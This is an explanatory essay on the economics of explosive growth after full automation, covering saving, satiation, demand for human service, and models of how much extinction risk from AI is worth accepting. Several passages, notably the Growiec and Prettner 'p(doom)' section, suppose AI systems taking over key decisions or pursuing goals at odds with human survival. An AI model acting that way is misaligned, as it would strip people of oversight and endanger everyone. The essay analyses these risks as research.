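The economy therefore has a slow mode and a fast mode. In the slow mode, better technology mainly raises saving. Hanson estimated that the share of capital used to make more capital rose from 7% in 1750 to 34% in 1995, while the return savers required rose only from 3% to 5%. The economy enters the fast mode as the share approaches 50%, when saving can hardly rise further, so better technology raises returns and growth instead.

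A technology can push an economy into the fast mode only if it raises the return on the worst project that anyone still funds. Very high returns in one industry are not enough, because rivals race to get there first and start so early that they can expect only an ordinary return. Hanson thought it unlikely that any single technology would be broad enough, but found that historical trends might lead to the fast mode around 2150. Machines that can do all work look broad enough, because investors could put almost any sum into machines that build machines and earn about the same return, until land or energy ran short.

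The evolutionary argument is less convincing than the economic one. Natural selection acted on people who were never thousands of times richer than their parents, so we can infer little from it about whether η would stay near 1 at such incomes.

### Satiation

Satiation is the point at which more consumption adds nothing a person values. As people approach it, η rises. In the simple formula

utility = 1 − e^(−c)

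η is equal to c. At the return and discount rate used above, growth is 48% when c is 1, 4.8% when c is 10 and 0.48% when c is 100. Consumption then rises by a constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. Even if r rose by 2% a year for ever, consumption would end up growing by only about 2% a year. This is the kind of preference that would defuse Trammell and Korinek's acceleration.

A ceiling on wellbeing is not enough to slow growth. With η constant at 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, yet consumption grows by 24% a year as long as the return lasts. Anyone who expects growth to slow because people will have nearly everything they want has to assume that each doubling of consumption reduces the value of an extra unit by a larger factor than the doubling before.

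Surveys of life satisfaction show little sign of satiation at today's incomes. Reported satisfaction tends to rise with the logarithm of income, so each doubling adds a similar amount, implying an η of about 1. But decades of explosive growth would raise incomes far above the highest in ordinary surveys, and answers on a scale from 0 to 10 cannot rise forever. Some of the satisfaction may also come from being richer than other people. The economist Richard Easterlin pointed out in 1974 that Americans had become much richer since the 1940s without reporting a clear gain in happiness, though economists still argue about how general that finding is.

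Financial behaviour gives conflicting evidence about η. Trammell's *New Products and Long Term Welfare* points out that people seem to have a high η when they face risk, since they hold bonds even though shares have earned far more. But when they save for a future in which they expect to be richer anyway, they behave as if η were low. Economists would predict much slower growth after full automation if they based their estimates of saving on the high η rather than the low one.

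### New things to want

Trammell's explanation for the conflict is that the range of goods keeps expanding. Each range of goods puts a ceiling on wellbeing, and inventions can raise that ceiling. In the talk, Trammell imagines an economy whose only consumer good is horses, named the Golden Horde after the Mongol kingdom. Its people would soon have about as many horses as they could use, and their economists might conclude that wellbeing had nearly reached its limit. Yet most people would prefer an ordinary middle-class life today to any number of horses.

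If people spread their spending evenly over all the products available, the value of extra consumption depends on how much they consume of each product. The saver's rule becomes

growth of consumption = (r − δ) / η + growth of the range of products

With η at 10, consumption grows by 14.8% a year if the range of products grows by 10% a year, compared with 4.8% if the range is fixed. Rich people may have little use for another dollar now but still save it, because there will be more kinds of things to buy later. A new product expands the range only if no quantity of the old products could replace it. Bigger loaves of bread do not qualify, since people could already buy two small ones.

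Trammell calls these thoughts preliminary, and expensive habits or a wish to keep up with richer neighbours could also explain the same behaviour. If product variety is the right explanation, advanced AI would have two opposing effects on saving. It would bring people closer to the ceiling by making existing goods plentiful, but raise the ceiling by inventing new ones. In a paper abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell also writes that standard models exaggerate how far growth will turn people away from consumption and towards other goals.

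Some wants may have no limit. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell's essay for Forethought, mentions extra years of life, research into new goods, and philanthropy. Someone who believes it is good to create happy artificial minds could spend any amount on them and would still value each new one as much as the first.

### Status, and savers who never have enough

Keynes thought that people would still want to be above others after their ordinary needs were met, and some goods that confer status cannot become more plentiful. Machines could copy the Mona Lisa almost perfectly, but Korinek (2024) observes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that people care whether a work is the original, partly because its scarcity makes it a status symbol. When everyone's income doubles, the price of these goods rises but their number stays the same.

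Competition for status need not slow the building of machines. Money spent on an old painting goes to the seller and uses up no steel or electricity. A collector who wants to outbid rivals in twenty years also has to keep pace with their wealth, and so has a reason to keep saving long after ordinary goods have lost their appeal. This competition can therefore keep an economy growing fast even when the growth leaves people no more satisfied on average.

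People can also compete to be the wealthiest or to own the most impressive investments. Forethought gives sports teams, racehorses and space companies as examples of assets that rich people buy partly for prestige. People who compete this way save the most, so over time they own a growing share of the economy.

This could happen quickly. Suppose that people with an η of 1 own 1% of all wealth, everyone else has an η of 10, and the return stays at 50%. The first group's wealth grows by 48% a year and everyone else's by 4.8%. The first group owns half of all wealth in just under eleven years. After twenty years it owns 98%, and the economy as a whole grows by about 47% a year, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

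This is a serious problem for the idea that satiation will end growth naturally. Even if most people were content with what they have, a small minority who are not could still set the growth rate. Taxes, large gifts or spendthrift heirs might break up their fortunes, but a low average appetite for wealth would not by itself end growth. AI systems that accumulate wealth would have the same effect as this minority.

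### Leisure and the limits of time

People can also take the benefits of technology as free time. While production still depends on people, this slows growth a little. Andreescu and colleagues estimate that hours of work have historically fallen by 0.15% for each 1% rise in productivity. At that ratio, a 1% rise in productivity raises output per person by about 0.85%. After full automation, taking time off would barely reduce output because machines would do nearly all the work. People could then work fifteen hours a week, or not at all, and the economy could still grow explosively.

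Time matters more as a limit on consumption. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1965 that the time it takes to enjoy something is often worth more than the money spent on it. Someone may skip a free film because they would rather do something else that evening. Each person has about sixteen waking hours a day, one appetite and one body, and machines cannot easily supply more of these. They can make each hour better, but if further improvements become hard to find, the fixed number of hours is a plausible reason for η to rise.

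### Would people want explosive growth?

In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (Wiblin and Harris 2024), Shulman, a researcher, describes a very rich future. If computers became as energy-efficient as the brain, which runs on 20 watts, capturing 5% or 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would power about 50,000 artificial minds for each person alive. Shulman values their work at $100 an hour, or around $50 billion a year per person.

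The post *Against Explosive Growth* questions Shulman's premise that people will want what explosive growth offers, such as becoming billionaires and having incredible entertainment for next to nothing. It argues that people dislike shocks, and that their deepest values include trust, feeling useful, overcoming real difficulties, wilderness and authenticity. Given a long period of reflection, it argues, they would keep some inconvenience so that they still needed one another, and growth would not become explosive this century.

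The two views conflict less than they appear to. The post accepts that explosive growth is fairly likely if business continues as usual, but argues that it would be a calamity. Its claims about what people would choose after reflection are tentative. The writer drafted the core of the argument in about ten minutes and reports low to medium confidence in that part. Shulman's premise is about what people would buy and fund if it were offered to them, and the behaviour of actual savers is better evidence of that than an imagined consensus.

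Even so, the post identifies a real weakness in treating private choices as evidence of how much growth people want. A family that wants a slower life can consume less, but if it invests the difference, it speeds growth up. It also cannot preserve a wilderness, or a community whose members depend on one another, by adjusting its savings. Only a collective decision could protect goods like these. One reader of the post answered that a sufficiently capable civilisation could grow fast and leave some communities undisturbed, and that waiting would lead to deaths that better technology would have prevented.

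### Services that people want from people

Preferences also affect growth through what people buy. Even if machines could do every job, customers might still insist on a person for some of them. Korinek divides the possible reasons into temporary and lasting barriers. The temporary ones include the time needed to build robots, the time customers need to trust them, and laws that require human judges and, for many treatments, human doctors. These barriers should weaken as machines prove reliable.

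Some work may also stay with people because they are human. A patient may want a therapist who has felt pain, and parents may want a carer whose affection for their child is real. Football supporters and ballet audiences want to watch another human perform at the limits of what a body can do. In many religions, only a person can perform certain rites. Korinek adds that people may have to remain the final judges of whether AI systems act on human values.

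Korinek expects even this demand to decline in many areas, since customers will have to give up more and more quality to get a human provider. Shulman gives the example of a robot nanny, which could be available day and night, know the child thoroughly, teach as well as the best teacher and give expert medical help in an emergency. Technology also couldn't make human care cheap, because every hour of service one person enjoys is an hour another person works. If incomes were roughly equal, parents would have to spend about as many hours serving other people as they bought for their own children.

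### A worked example of slowing growth

A mild taste for human service can still have a large effect on the growth figures. Forethought uses the formula

utility = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L is the quantity of human service. The formula strongly favours machines, because machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of wellbeing and human service at most 1. Suppose L stays at 1, because the number of people and their hours do not change, while K starts at 1 and grows by 50% a year. Prices are proportional to the value of an extra unit, and measured growth is the average growth of all goods, weighted by spending.

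| Years passed | Machine-made goods | Price of a machine-made good, in units of human service | Share of spending on human service | Measured growth of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 9% | 45% |
| 1.7 | 2 | 3.7 | 12% | 44% |
| 3.4 | 4 | 0.5 | 33% | 33% |
| 5.1 | 8 | 0.009 | 93% | 3.4% |
| 6.8 | 16 | 0.000003 | over 99.99% | almost zero |

Within seven years, machine-made goods are practically free and people spend nearly all their money on one another's time. Their wellbeing has risen by about half, from 7.0 to 10.6 units. Factory output still grows by 50% a year, but hardly any of that growth appears in measured consumption.

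The outcome depends on η for machine-made goods. If η were exactly 1, spending shares would never change and measured growth would stay at 45%. If η were constant at 2, spending would shift to human service more gradually, but the end result would be the same. GDP also includes investment, so it would grow faster than consumption if owners kept building machines. But in this example they would soon have little reason to, because extra machine-made goods would be almost worthless to them.

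### What buyers pay for a human maker

The economist Alex Imas, who doubts that double-digit growth is near, thinks that a shift of this kind is likely in rich countries. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, an essay from April 2026, calls the part of the economy where the human being is part of the product the "relational sector". It includes teaching, nursing, hospitality, therapy, craft and the arts. (The Irish Times' *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind had just appointed Imas its director of AGI economics.)

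Imas compares the change with the decline of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2% now. Farms became far more productive, but people can eat only so much, so spending and jobs moved elsewhere. The economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri attribute over 75% of such shifts to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. What rich households buy today may therefore indicate what everyone will want later. In 2022, the top fifth of American households by income spent 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the ratio was much higher for eating out, entertainment and education.

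Imas also reports experiments on how exclusivity affects demand. In work with Kristof Madarasz, participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group of other people could not get it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been trying to impress anyone. In a later experiment with Graelin Mandel, people bid on art prints. They valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, and an AI-generated print 21% more. Imas concludes that AI involvement makes a work seem reproducible no matter how few copies exist.

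These results are better evidence of a taste for exclusivity than of a taste for human service. The two percentages measure how much exclusivity added to the price of each kind of print, not how much more buyers paid for human work overall. A company could also sell machine-made prints in limited editions and still earn the smaller premium.

Stated preferences may also exaggerate the effect. In an experiment with 654 participants, *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) compared people's opinions of creative work with their willingness to pay for it. In a related article, *Would you read a story written by a machine?* (2025), Abel and Johnson suggest that human authorship may matter less to readers than they think.

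Imas points out that relational services already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. That figure is weak evidence about the future, because schools and hospitals employ people mainly for work that machines cannot yet do. The test will be whether people still choose human nurses when robot nurses are as good and much cheaper. Imas's one suggestive case is Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas. But those baristas also make the coffee and clear the tables, so a taste for human service may not be the only reason they were hired.

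### Can human service keep its share?

Trammell doubts that it can, noting in a comment on Imas's essay that since the Dark Ages the rich have probably spent a larger share of their money than the poor on human-made goods and services. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet they spend almost nothing on human performers. American arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of GDP, and pay in those industries is less than 0.6% of GDP.

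This is probably because inventors kept finding other things for people to buy. In the essay for Forethought, Trammell imagines that economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend all their income on songs. Instead, people invented new goods such as cars and smartphones. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink has a beloved identity that no rival can copy, but its share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% as other companies introduced new drinks.

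Limited time also reduces demand for human service. An hour with a human storyteller is an hour away from machine-made entertainment, and as that entertainment improves, people give up more by choosing the storyteller. If it becomes good enough, they might decline the storyteller even for free. Many of the other scarce things people could buy, such as beaches, historical artefacts and newly invented products, need little human labour.

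Imas accepts that the labour share may well fall, but argues that human service will remain a substantial part of rich economies. On this account, factory-made shirts displaced tailors because most families were too poor to care who had made a shirt, and that reason disappears once shirts cost almost nothing. A study by the economist Joachim Hubmer finds that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, but that the country's labour share has fallen anyway because technology kept creating new uses for capital. People will probably go on paying for some human services, but the case that these will dominate spending is much weaker.

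### When new goods slow measured growth

Even if invention stops human service from taking over, it may not bring back fast measured growth. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives the example of an economy that produces only food, and produces 5% more of it each year. Someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances rises by 1% a year. People gradually tire of extra food and spend more on music, so measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%. They have as much food as they would have had otherwise, and music as well, so banning string quartets would make everyone worse off even though it would raise measured growth.

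In a more extreme model of Trammell's, every good eventually becomes free and available in unlimited quantities, as digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* nearly are today. By the time that happens to any one good, people have moved their spending to newer goods that are still scarce. GDP growth therefore stays constant, at 400% a year in the example, and would be lower if new goods were invented more slowly. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii 2025) similarly shows that GDP can keep growing at a positive rate when a constant number of new goods appears each year, without any exponential rise in the quantity, quality or variety of goods.

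Trammell estimates about a one in three chance that some good in fixed supply, such as land, parts of government or "the human touch", permanently holds GDP growth to no more than about ten times today's rate. If machines automate everything else too, Trammell's central guess for peak growth is a million or more times today's rate. That guess is based on an octopus's ability to multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and it is far above any estimate based on actual factories. Together, the guesses give a median peak of about ten times today's growth rate, roughly the threshold for explosive growth. The uncertainty is enormous, and Trammell admits to being better at producing insights than at weighing them.

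The examples are more useful than the odds because they show that slow GDP growth after full automation would not prove that the machines had failed or that people had stopped wanting more. To measure how fast an economy uses up natural resources, Trammell recommends tracking energy consumption instead of GDP. If goods were nearly free and nurses were expensive, measured GDP could grow by 3% a year while energy use doubled every few years.

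## How much danger people would accept for faster growth

AI powerful enough to multiply output might also kill everyone, either because someone misuses it or because it pursues goals that conflict with human survival. Several economists and philosophers have calculated how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for AI's potential benefits. Their answers range from 0.001% to 97%, and differences in a few assumptions about what people value explain most of that range.

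### The price of a year of life

Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) starts from estimates of what Americans will pay to avoid small risks of death, which put the value of a 40-year-old's life at around $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times what an average American consumes in a year, a ratio written here as v.

Suppose that using AI makes consumption grow by g a year but brings an annual risk h that everyone dies. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

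h × v < g

If growth (g) is 10% and the risk (h) is 1%, the risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption and the growth to gaining 10%, so people should go ahead. If h is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12% and they should stop at once. Jones made up both values of h to illustrate the trade-off.

People should eventually stop accepting even the lower risk. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so v rises. In this example, they should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on η, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value.

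| η | v after consumption doubles | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 13 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 25.5 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Rich people with a high η would therefore much rather have extra years of life than extra goods. Poorer people have more reason to accept the risk. With η at 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of only 2.5. At an annual risk of 2%, that person would want to use AI for more than five years, while the average American would not use it at all.

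### The highest acceptable risk

Jones's second model has a single risk, p, at the moment people adopt AI. They should accept it if (1 − p) times their wellbeing with AI exceeds their wellbeing without it, so the highest acceptable risk is

p* = 1 − (wellbeing without AI / wellbeing with AI)

Take η = 2 and set today's consumption at 1. Jones's numbers then make the value of a year of life 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. People discount future years by 2%, half of it for impatience (after allowing for births) and half for the 1% chance of dying each year. If consumption grows at a rate g, total wellbeing is

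7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g)

Wellbeing comes to 325 at the usual 2% growth and 341.7 at 10% growth. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Even infinite consumption tomorrow would raise wellbeing to only 350 and the acceptable risk to only 7.1%.

People would accept more risk if AI also lengthened their lives. Suppose it halves the death rate, so that life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200. The discount rate then falls from 2% to 1.5%, wellbeing with 10% growth rises to 458, and the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Longer lives have this effect because each extra year adds its full value, whereas extra consumption can only raise a year's value from 6 towards 7.

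| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If η is exactly 1, people would accept any risk short of certain death in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason not to apply an η estimated from ordinary incomes to far higher ones.

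Leaders of AI companies have put the chance of human extinction at around 10% to 25%. With η at 2, that risk is far too high if AI only makes people richer, but acceptable if it doubles their lifespans. But this compares risky AI now with never having such AI. Jones points out that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Ordinary medicine could also lengthen lives in the meantime, which would leave less for AI to add.

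Weak links may also make the gains arrive later than the danger. If 10% growth began 20 years after people took the risk, the acceptable risk with η at 2 would fall from 4.9% to 2.3%.

### When a representative person would refuse AI

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a more detailed set of scenarios. ("p(doom)" is AI researchers' slang for the probability of human extinction.) AI that can do all work arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the main decisions with probability p₂. Its goals then conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they do not, there is still a probability p₄ that the AI fails to correct its goals when circumstances change. The chance of extinction or permanent loss of control is

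p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Growiec and Prettner do not estimate the four probabilities. If each were 50%, the total would be 19%. If arrival and takeover were certain and the other two were 30% each, the total would be 51%.

This framework makes the strong assumption that growth explodes only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. People might keep control of a few major decisions and let machines handle the rest, and the models of machines building machines require no more delegation than that. But if high-level decisions are a weak link, people who insist on making them will give up some growth.

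The welfare calculation compares 1.75% growth without a takeover to much faster growth with one. These are the results for 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%:

| | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | 45% | 0.001% |
| Earliest acceptable date if extinction is certain | 42 years after takeover | 379 years |
| Extinction risk that keeps rising with consumption | acceptable if it rises very slowly | never acceptable |

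With η at 2, then, the representative person would rather not develop the technology unless it were almost perfectly safe. Growiec and Prettner publish a result that is inconsistent with this. They conclude that AI with a 30% risk of immediate extinction and a 30% risk later is acceptable if the later danger is at least 1,785 years away. The immediate risk alone is about 26,000 times their own limit, so AI would be unacceptable however distant the later danger was.

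The 0.001% figure is also much less informative than it looks. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption against the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With η at 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Changing that value to six alone would raise the acceptable risk to about 8%. With η at 1, Growiec and Prettner's model values a year of life at about eleven years of consumption, which is much closer to the value implied by how people behave.

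Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption people would give up for safety. Even with η at 1, the representative person would give up 87.5% of it every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds because consumption in this case grows by 30% a year, so giving up that much means reaching each level of consumption about seven years later. The figure is for removing the risk completely, and does not show how much safety another billion dollars would buy.

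Their conclusion that the world spends far too little on AI safety is still convincing. They cite an estimate that about $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. If a life is worth $10 million, as in Jones's figures, a 40-year-old American would value removing a 1% chance of death at $100,000, and 500 such people would together value it at as much as was spent that year.

### Adopting AI gradually

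The world can adopt AI gradually. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology at a different time. The technology may lead to a disaster, such as cyberattacks that disrupt production or disinformation that damages democracy, and some industries may then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so it is best to start with the safest industries and gradually add others.

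In their example, a disaster has a 20% chance of happening and, if it does, arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without one, the chance has fallen to about 8%. A disaster would do damage worth one to five times an affected industry's output, and half of the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%.

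In this model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly, partly because it also does more damage when it goes wrong. Also, when output grows almost as fast as people discount the future, most of the benefit lies far ahead, so waiting a few years loses little of it. If the damage were smaller than the technology's output, faster growth would be a reason to adopt it sooner.

Unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the harm. Industries may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company, for example, could profit from AI disinformation even if the damage to democracy were enormous. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each industry could correct both problems. If that is impractical, a government could ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until the evidence improves.

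The model works only if growth stays below the discount rate (4% in the example), so it does not cover explosive growth. It also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how little they use the technology. If problems appear only in use, people would learn more from limited trials than from waiting. The economist Joshua Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. That may be true of recoverable harms, but companies could not be made to pay after an extinction.

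### What a delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the strongest case against waiting in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI far more capable than people might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and successful AI would let them keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching AI immediately raises life expectancy if

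(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk p below 97%. This depends heavily on the extra centuries. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. If people discounted future years by 3%, it would be 44% even with the full 1,400.

Safety research makes some delay worthwhile. If the initial risk is p₀ and research reduces it at a rate r, the delay that gives today's population the longest expected lives is

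delay = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here m₀ is the annual death rate now (1/40) and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If research halves it each year, the best delay is about four years. If research reduces it by 10% a year, the best delay is about nine years, and the risk at launch is still 19%. If research reduces it by only 1% a year, waiting helps so little that it is best to launch at once.

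The formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It uses a death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day are about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The average person has 40 years left, but most of the deaths would come towards the end of that period. With the actual death rate, the nine-year delay becomes about twenty years, although the rate would rise as today's population aged.

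Bostrom suggests developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full use, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the real system to test. A badly run pause could do harm if work moved to armed forces or less careful countries, if chips and algorithms kept improving until a sudden jump followed the pause, or if a temporary ban became permanent. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, because such a pause ends automatically when a rival catches up.

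### Whose risk, and whose gain

These calculations mostly describe one typical person, but the gains from AI may be very unequal while the danger is the same for everyone. In Jones's model with η at 2, someone whose consumption growth rises from 2% to 3% would accept a risk of only 1.5%, and someone who gains nothing would accept none. Ruan (2026) objects in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that consumption and survival leave out much of a good life, including agency, relationships and meaning.

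A single person also cannot consent for everyone. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing you and your family, and any sane passenger would refuse. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

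This exposes a flaw in the surgery comparison, since a patient who chooses an operation does not put everyone else at risk. But waiting also imposes a risk on people who may not have agreed to it. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch, and a healthier majority could outvote them. Growiec and Prettner suggest that the decision may instead fall to a few company leaders who are less cautious than most people and feel pressure from competitors.

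Considering future generations widens the disagreement. Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive today and leaves future people for later work, which Häggström considers reckless. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, one percentage point of extinction risk shortens its expected future by 10,000 years, far more than any plausible delay. In earlier work, Bostrom himself used this kind of reasoning to justify very long delays.

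In Jones's model, however, concern for the future does not always favour caution. With infinite consumption, η at 2 and very little discounting, the acceptable extinction risk is 3% if lifespans stay the same and 91% if they double. Every later generation would live longer too, and the model counts the resulting larger population as a benefit. Someone who cares more about whether humanity survives than about how many people are alive at once would reject that result. Jones also notes that the model treats the certain death of a tenth of humanity as no better than a 10% chance of extinction, which many people would dispute.

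### Growing through a dangerous period

Another argument for speed is that a richer world might be safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in 2020 that humanity is in a "time of perils", able to build extremely dangerous technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Growiec and Prettner give the underlying equation as

annual extinction risk = constant × consumption^ε / safety^β

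The risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, each year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, so they should spend more of their resources on safety. The risk first rises and then falls, and faster growth makes it fall sooner.

For example, suppose the world faces a 0.2% risk of extinction each year until it is eight times richer. At 2% growth, the dangerous period lasts 105 years and the total risk is 19%. At 10% growth, it lasts 22 years and the total risk is 4%. But if the faster growth raised the annual risk to 1%, the total would be 20%, about the same as at 2% growth.

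The argument works best for dangers that persist from year to year, such as nuclear war. It is weaker when AI is the source of both the growth and the danger, because faster growth then leaves less time to make AI safe. It also requires someone to shift spending towards safety as the danger grows. Competing countries might not do so, and neither would an AI in control whose goals were fixed before anyone understood the risk.

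Advanced AI might still reduce other dangers, for example by countering engineered diseases. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk from AI against these other risks. In the model, humanity should delay launching AGI as long as another year of safety work would cut AI risk by more than that year's extinction risk from other causes. If the other risks total 0.1% a year and safety work reduces AI risk by a tenth each year, humanity should launch once AI risk has fallen to about 1%. Binder finds that humanity could rationally accept an AI risk of a few per cent. People who care only about their own survival would accept more, since they will die of something else if they wait. Binder therefore warns that spreading better safety techniques may not always make extinction less likely, because it could persuade such people to launch sooner.

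## Choosing a steady-state economy

To end growth on purpose, a society able to grow explosively would need a rule that binds everyone. Even if most people no longer wanted growth, a small minority of keen savers could still set the growth rate. The society would also have to cope with any country that kept growing.

### Daly's institutions

Daly proposed three institutions in 1974: one to keep throughput below ecological limits, one to limit inequality and one to stabilise the population. Inequality needs a limit because a government without growth can no longer promise the poor a share of future riches. Daly, in *Top 10 Policies for a Steady State Economy*, later described how the limit on resources would work:

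1. The government sets a yearly quota for each basic resource, starting with fossil fuels.
2. It auctions permits up to that quota and gives none away to existing users.
3. Buyers use the permits or resell them, so the resources go to whoever values them most.
4. The revenue replaces payroll taxes and reduces income tax for the lowest paid.

The quota usually applies at the mine or the well, because extraction happens in fewer places than pollution and is easier to monitor. Daly preferred quotas to taxes because taxes mostly lead people to switch from one resource to another, while total use can keep rising. A high enough tax would also reduce the total, but the government would have to keep raising it as the economy grew, and would soon fall behind if machines could double in number every year.

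Daly suggested limiting the highest income to 100 times the lowest, for example $2 million and $20,000 a year. American companies had a ratio of 500 or more, while universities and the armed forces managed with 15 or 20. The 1974 plan controlled population with birth licences that people could buy and sell, an idea from the economist Kenneth Boulding. The only population proposals in the later list are voluntary contraception everywhere and a balance between arrivals (births and immigrants) and departures (deaths and emigrants).

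Daly also wanted to tighten the limits gradually and to stay well below what nature can bear. In an article for Solutions Journal, he compared life near the limit to life on a submarine, where the captain has absolute authority, and argued that democracy needs some room for error. The faster an economy grows, the sooner it uses up that room.

### The same rules once machines do the work

Full automation would make the permits extremely valuable. Suppose a robot costs $30,000, lasts ten years and produces goods worth $50,000 a year after other costs. Replacing it costs $3,000 a year. If consumption is constant, the saver's rule implies that investors need a return equal to their discount rate, say 2%, which adds $600 a year. The remaining profit would normally lead firms to build more robots, but the quota prevents this, so they would compete for permits and bid up to $46,400 a year for each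 robot. At that price, the public would receive about 93% of the $50,000 through the auction.

That could pay for a generous minimum income when few people earn wages. But it requires honest competition. A handful of large firms could agree to bid low, or a government could sell permits cheaply to its friends.

Technology could keep improving under a constant quota. If each unit of energy and materials provides 2% more service every year, people get twice as much service after 35 years, such as better medicine or quieter, more comfortable homes. Or they could lower the quota by 2% a year. Service would then stay the same while throughput halved in 35 years, which would return land and water to nature. As long as production still needs people, they could also take the gains as shorter working hours. Daly wanted workers to have far more choice over the length of their working day, week and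 year.

Quotas on extraction alone would not be enough to maintain a steady state after full automation, because using sunlight does not deplete it. Machines could cover the land with solar panels even if the fossil fuel quota were zero. A steady state would therefore also need limits on land use and total energy use.

A stable population would be harder to maintain if people lived much longer. A population of 8 billion would stay constant with 100 million births a year if people lived for 80 years, but with fewer than 6 million if they lived for 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's example. Voluntary contraception would probably not keep births that low, so a society would have to choose between strict limits on births and a growing population. Limits on births would not cover artificial minds, but a limit on energy use would restrict how many could run at once.

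Critics on the left think Daly kept too much of capitalism. In *Against steady-state economics*, Vettese (2020) argues that Daly overestimated how well regulation can hold a capitalist economy steady. Limits on income and wealth could also drive away money and skilled workers, a risk Buch-Hansen discusses in *Degrowth through income and wealth caps*. Skilled workers would matter less after full automation, but a company could still move its robots and software to a country without quotas.

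Daly himself thought that only a serious crash would give such a programme a chance. This is a particular problem for a society made rich by machines, which would have to accept limits while growth still seemed to be going well.

### AI in an economy that seeks growth

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extend this tradition to advanced AI. They belong to the post-growth movement, which rejects GDP growth as a goal for rich countries. They argue that we cannot expect AI to serve human wellbeing if the economy that produces it has other goals.

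They argue that a growth-seeking economy makes AI more dangerous. Companies in a race for profit and market share have less reason to put safety first. When AI makes production more efficient, firms produce more instead of using fewer resources, which economists call the rebound effect. The owners of AI may replace workers and keep the gains. An AI that learned to pursue endless growth might also treat people as one more resource, a danger Pueyo had raised in 2018.

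The argument about competition is the strongest of these, because it depends only on ordinary business incentives. The claim about what AI would learn is much weaker, because developers do not train AI systems to maximise GDP, and O'Neill and colleagues give no evidence that systems absorb the goals of the economy around them.

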